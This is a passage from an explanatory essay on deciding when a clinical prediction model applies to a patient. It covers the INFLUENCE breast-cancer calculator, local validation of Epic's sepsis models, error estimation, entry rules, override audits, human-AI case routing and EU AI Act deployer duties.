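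Predicting what happens after a treatment is different from predicting what would happen if the doctor chose another one. INFLUENCE takes the patient's treatment as an input, including the type of surgery and whether she had radiotherapy or chemotherapy. A doctor could change that input, see the predicted risk change, and assume that the treatment caused the difference. But doctors had not chosen the treatments in the records at random. For this reason, Van Maaren and colleagues say that nobody should use the model to choose a treatment.

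Suppose 300 women with aggressive tumours received chemotherapy, which cut their risk of recurrence from 10% to 6%. Another 700 women with milder tumours did not, and their risk was 3%. If the records do not fully capture what made the first group's tumours aggressive, the model will associate chemotherapy with a higher risk. A doctor who compared the model's predictions for a new patient with and without chemotherapy might conclude that it does harm, although it prevented 12 recurrences in the first group.

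Something similar seems to happen with breast reconstruction. Van Maaren and colleagues found that immediate reconstruction was associated with the risk of recurrence, and they explain that women with a better outlook have it more often. The prediction changes with that input because having reconstruction helps to identify women who were already at lower risk.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call problems of this kind causal blind spots. In the terms used for the 19-year-old defendant, coverage can be good and the prediction correct, and the model can still be the wrong one for the decision. The doctor has to compare the decision at hand with the one the model was built to support, as well as the patient with the training patients.

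Anyone who looked closely at the inputs could have seen a sign that the calculator was not meant for deciding whether to operate. For women who had no drug treatment before their operation, the calculator's inputs include the size and spread of the tumour as a pathologist recorded them after surgery, which nobody knows when making that decision. Evidencio's *User Manual for The INFLUENCE 3.0 Version 1* also states that the tool is for patients who have already had curative treatment.

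No one knows how often clinicians notice such signs. Zhao and colleagues found that developers had tested only one of the 21 tools with patients in practice and none with healthcare providers.

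## Rules and procedures for deciding when a model applies

A hospital can test a tool like the breast-cancer calculator on its own patients before using it, block its use for certain cases, or change how and when clinicians record their judgements. With such procedures, it doesn't have to rely on each doctor to notice that the tool is unsuitable for a decision. Researchers have tested few of these procedures on judgements of whether a new case resembles a model's training cases. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as diagnosing disease or selecting recruits, and may not apply to these judgements.

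### Local testing before use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model from the records of three health-care organisations, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). The University of Michigan's hospital was not one of the three, so its doctors had reason to wonder whether the model suited their patients.

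Researchers there tested the model's predictions against what happened to the patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of sepsis patients, and generated alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. According to Tech Brew (2021), Epic replied that the researchers' scenario lacked the "validation, analysis, and tuning" that organisations must do before they deploy the model.

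Comparing patients with the training sample would probably have missed two of the main problems with Epic's sepsis model. First, Epic used billing codes to define sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a Michigan researcher called these codes imprecise. Second, the model used doctors' own actions, such as ordering antibiotics, as signs of sepsis, so a patient could match the training sample perfectly and still get a high score only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues measured how this affected the model's performance on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after treatment had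 begun.

The same figures show that the result of a local test depends on which scores it counts. A hospital might have kept the model if it counted every score, but would have dropped it if it counted only scores from before treatment.

The Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

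In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. But the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold. Because every site had adjusted the model, the study cannot show how much the adjustment helped.

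A test that starts after launch can make a model look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and Wong and colleagues used those orders to decide who had sepsis. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the launch, which suggests that the effect was small. A silent trial, in which clinicians do not see the model's predictions, avoids the problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends using such a trial to count how often patients fall outside the group a model supports. A hospital would then know how often its clinicians will have to judge whether a patient resembles the model's training cases. There is still no formal guidance on running silent trials, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026).

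The main drawback of local testing is the time needed to collect outcomes. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. Even a large study may include few unusual patients. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Wong and colleagues had about a year of data, with 103,818 hospital visits and 1,850 cases of sepsis. If 2% of the sepsis patients were unlike the training sample, there would be only 37 of them, and they might be unusual in different ways. Local testing can therefore show whether a model suits a hospital, but it leaves much of the uncertainty about an individual patient unresolved.

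### Estimating error without local outcomes

A hospital considering a new model may know its patients' features but not yet have any outcomes to compare with the predictions. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate the model's error at the new hospital from outcomes at the original one. They correct for two differences: the new hospital has a different mix of patients, and the original hospital knows the outcome only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. One form of the correction is

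expected error = average of r(x) × (D / π(x)) × L,

taken over all the original hospital's patients. Here L is the model's error for a patient, D is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if it isn't, π(x) is the chance that doctors test a patient like x, and r(x) is the density ratio, which compares how common such patients are at the two hospitals.

Suppose the original hospital has 50 patients over 80 and 950 others, and its doctors test 20% of the older group and 40% of the rest. The model is wrong about 3 of the 10 older patients tested and 38 of the 380 others, so its error rate among tested patients is 10.5%. At the new hospital, people over 80 make up 20% of patients instead of 5%, so their share is 4 times as large and the share of other patients is 0.84 times as large. Each error on an older patient gets a weight of 4 / 0.2 = 20, and each other error gets a weight of 0.84 / 0.4 = 2.1.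 The estimated error rate at the new hospital is (3 × 20 + 38 × 2.1) / 1,000, or 14%. The full method also predicts the model's error for each kind of patient, which makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.

Ulichney and Coston tried the method on records from American intensive-care units. They first simulated outcomes for real patients so they could calculate the true error. At the three hospitals with a different mix of patients, their method's estimate was less biased than those of three other methods. When they used real outcomes, they could compare the methods' estimates with each other but not with the true error, because nobody knows the results of tests that doctors never ordered.

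The method cannot estimate the error for 19-year-olds from a sample that starts at age 25. Its estimates are also biased if the relation between features and outcomes differs between the hospitals, or if doctors decided whom to test using facts missing from the records. The available data cannot rule out either problem. A high estimated error is therefore a good reason to reject a model early, but a model with a low estimated error still needs a silent trial.

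### Entry criteria

Once developers know where a model fails, they can make the software withhold its predictions in those cases, so clinicians don't have to remember the limit. For example, scores from Epic's second sepsis model are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic recommends setting them aside.

Wong and colleagues measured how many sepsis patients this rule leaves without a usable score in time. The share ranged from 9.8% at Emory to 30.1% at Michigan. These patients met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count. The share depends partly on how quickly a hospital can run the test.

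Whether to block a model's prediction for a case also depends on what will replace it. Liu and colleagues' experiments included two kinds of case outside the training sample, and only one was worth blocking. Blocking predictions for defendants under 25 would not have lowered accuracy, because people working alone did about as well as the model. Blocking predictions for short biographies would have lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points.

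An entry rule can also check that a model suits the decision. The breast-cancer calculator could require users to confirm that the patient has completed curative treatment before it continues.

Entry rules always give the same answer for the same case, but they catch only the problems their designers anticipated. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, describe image classifiers that were trained on patients of mixed ages and raised many false alarms on X-rays of children's wrists, which contain growth plates. A rule that only checked whether a child's age fell within the training sample's range might have accepted these X-rays.

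### Recording one's own estimate first

Clinicians can write down their own estimate before they see the model's, to avoid anchoring on it. The apartment experiments offer tentative evidence that this helps with unusual cases.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. In one version, the radiologists always gave an unaided assessment first. The researchers found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality. The procedure also takes time because clinicians must assess each case twice.

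It may be more useful as a source of data. If clinicians also note in advance whether they think the model covers the patient, the hospital can check those judgements against the model's errors, which it usually can't do with records of overrides.

### Judging named respects separately

Another procedure replaces one overall impression with several narrower judgements. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes redesigning the interviews that the Israeli army used to assess recruits. The interviewers' overall evaluations had been almost useless for predicting how well soldiers would do. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before starting the next. The sum of the scores predicted performance much better, and so did an overall impression that interviewers gave after scoring the traits.

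A hospital could adapt this to resemblance judgements with four questions:

- Did the training sample include patients with this combination of age and illness?
- Do staff here measure the model's inputs in the same way?
- Is the patient taking anything that changes what an input means, as a beta blocker does for the pulse?
- Did the developers build the model for this decision?

Abdelqader and colleagues propose seven questions for clinicians to ask about an AI tool. One of them, "Were patients like mine studied?", covers most of the judgement about whether a new case resembles the training cases. The authors suggest considering the source population, care setting, mix of cases and performance in subgroups. They present the seven questions as advice and report no test of them.

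In the closest test of this kind of judgement, Meader and colleagues gave reviewers a checklist of specific questions, but the reviewers' agreement on whether a trial's patients were applicable was no better than chance. Telling people which features to compare probably helps only if they can look up the answer. Typical data descriptions don't let them do that for combinations of age and illness.

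The rule for combining the answers also affects how often clinicians wrongly reject a prediction. Suppose that, on each of the four questions, a clinician wrongly sees a problem for 10% of ordinary patients, and that these mistakes are independent. A clinician who rejects the prediction after seeing any one problem would reject it for 34% of ordinary patients (1 − 0.9⁴).

### Averaging independent judges

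If three clinicians each judge correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time on a misleading kind of case, the majority will be right 35% of the time. A majority vote could likewise make chemists less accurate when they compare drawings of oxymorphone and naloxone, two drugs with similar structures but opposite effects.

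Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (*Boosting Medical Diagnostics by Pooling Independent Judgments*, 2016) combined doctors' separate diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of the best doctor in the group when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed widely. European regulators already pool judgements of resemblance by voting on whether two molecules are similar, but Franco and colleagues did not test whether those votes predicted how the molecules behave.

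Clinicians would have to record their answers before discussing the case, or the first to speak might influence the rest. A hospital could save time by asking for three judgements only when a detector flags a patient. The detector in the earlier example flagged 116 of 1,000 patients, so clinicians would still have to make 348 judgements, though only 18 of the flagged patients were unusual.

### Audited reasons for overrides

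A hospital can also require clinicians to give a reason for each override and have an auditor check those reasons later. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of experiments, found that people think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know and who is interested in how they reached the decision. When they know that person's views, they tend to conform to them. A clinician who believes that the auditor favours the model may therefore just follow it.

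Clinicians' reasons for overriding a model must be specific enough to compare with outcomes. Suppose a model is wrong for 15% of patients. Clinicians override it 200 times, giving "older than anyone in the sample" as the reason 80 times and "doesn't fit my impression" 120 times. If the model was wrong in 32 of the 80 age overrides (40%) and 18 of the 120 impression overrides (15%), age is a useful reason and the impression is no better than picking patients at random. Often the hospital will not know whether the model was wrong, because the override changed the patient's treatment.

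If clinicians must give a reason only when they override the model, agreeing with it takes less work, and they may stop making good overrides along with bad ones. Also asking them to give reasons for a random sample of the predictions they accept would reduce this imbalance. Abdelqader and colleagues recommend audit trails and monitoring of override patterns, but the experiments on accountability did not involve judging whether a model applies.

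### Giving each case to a person or a model

Many of these procedures rely on a person combining the model's prediction with their own judgement. The radiology experiment suggests that it is often better to use one or the other. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses got better when the prediction was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The radiologists did have something to add, because their diagnoses improved when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not use.

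Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 4. A patient with the shadow then has a 31% probability of disease. If the AI's warning is based on the same shadow, it adds no information. A radiologist who counts it as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at 64%.

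Because of these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would be best handled by both together, so better training could change the conclusion.

Combining can be risky even for a perfectly rational person who is unsure how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who can add some weight on an AI's forecast to their own. In their basic model, this is guaranteed to help only if

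γ < δv,

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the forecaster's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variance in the forecaster's own estimates that is error. If δ is 0.5 and v is 0.4, the guarantee holds for γ below 0.2. For a better forecaster, with v at 0.1, it holds only below 0.05.

When the errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other, γ is zero or negative, and any AI forecast with some minimum of real information will help. But in data on forecasting and social science, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to make errors in the same direction. They say that uncertainty about an AI's quality often comes from cases unlike earlier ones. Someone with a good estimate of their own may reasonably ignore the AI's prediction in such a case.

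Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, derive a rule for choosing who decides. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of cases that people classify correctly after seeing x. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following them directly will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The system should therefore automate a case when

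max(x, 1 − x) > V(x),

and otherwise give it to a person. If the AI is 95% sure and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time, automation is better. If it is 60% sure and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide.

The researchers tested the rule in an online fact-checking experiment. The best design automated the cases on which the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability. Hiding that probability from people made almost no difference. Collecting people's own estimates and combining them with the AI's would not have helped much either. When the researchers ran five designs in a second experiment, accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of what they had predicted. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, people would still receive a substantial share of cases, but the system would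 be negligibly more accurate than full automation.

Sorting cases by the AI's confidence assumes that its probabilities are accurate, but they may not be for a case unlike the training sample. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a 95% probability that an aeroplane is a cat, this rule would leave that case to the AI. An entry rule or a detector therefore has to screen cases first, and someone still has to decide what the entry rule should exclude.

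### Cases that no rule foresaw

Toma and Yusupov defend the opposite position, that a clinician's judgement has to connect population statistics to the individual patient. They accept that a model can estimate one patient's risk, but argue that it can't give the certainty a diagnosis often requires. Their example is a pneumonia detector that identifies 95% of patients with the disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. After a positive result, the clinician still doesn't know whether this patient has pneumonia.

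Clinical judgement doesn't necessarily remove that uncertainty. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, about 51% of the detector's positive results are right. A clinician who examines the patient may find facts that raise or lower that figure, but one who finds nothing new has no better basis for a decision.

Toma and Yusupov's argument about skill is a stronger objection to automation. They expect clinicians' expertise to decline if software handles the routine cases and clinicians see only the hardest ones. Clinicians who rarely see ordinary patients may also become worse at recognising unusual ones. A hospital could still send a random tenth of the easy cases to clinicians. This might reduce accuracy somewhat, but it would keep clinicians in practice and provide a check on the automated decisions.

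The two positions differ most on cases that nobody anticipated. Suppose a model uses temperature to estimate the risk of infection, and a new drug that suppresses fever is introduced after the model was built. No entry rule covers the drug, and a detector doesn't flag a patient taking it because the patient's recorded features look ordinary. The model estimates a low risk with high confidence, so the software automates the decision and nobody examines the case. A clinician who knew about the drug and the model's use of temperature could have caught the mistake.

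However, a hospital can't limit clinicians' discretion to unforeseen cases, because it can't list those cases in advance. General discretion can make decisions worse, since 90% of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The evidence seems to better support a narrower power, under which staff could withdraw a case from automation by naming a fact that others can check and explaining how it affects the prediction. A nurse could cite a new drug, but not a general feeling that the patient was different. After a few such reports, the hospital could add an entry rule for the drug. This proposal is based on evidence from other tasks, and it would work only if somebody saw the patient before the automated decision took effect.

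Unforeseen changes that affect many patients at once are easier to catch. Abdelqader and colleagues note that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably during it. A hospital that kept comparing predictions with outcomes could have noticed this without judging whether the model applied to each patient.

### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. As far as they control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Deployers are therefore partly responsible for judging whether a model applies. But because the standard is the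 intended purpose, a patient can meet it without resembling anyone in the training sample.

Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that these people can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The Act sets no standard for how accurately they must recognise cases that the system handles badly.

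These duties have not yet taken effect because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including sorting emergency patients by urgency and some assessments of the risk of reoffending. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

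Deployers will also have to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, generally at least six months. Auditing predictions that a person would reoffend within two years would require keeping the logs for much longer.
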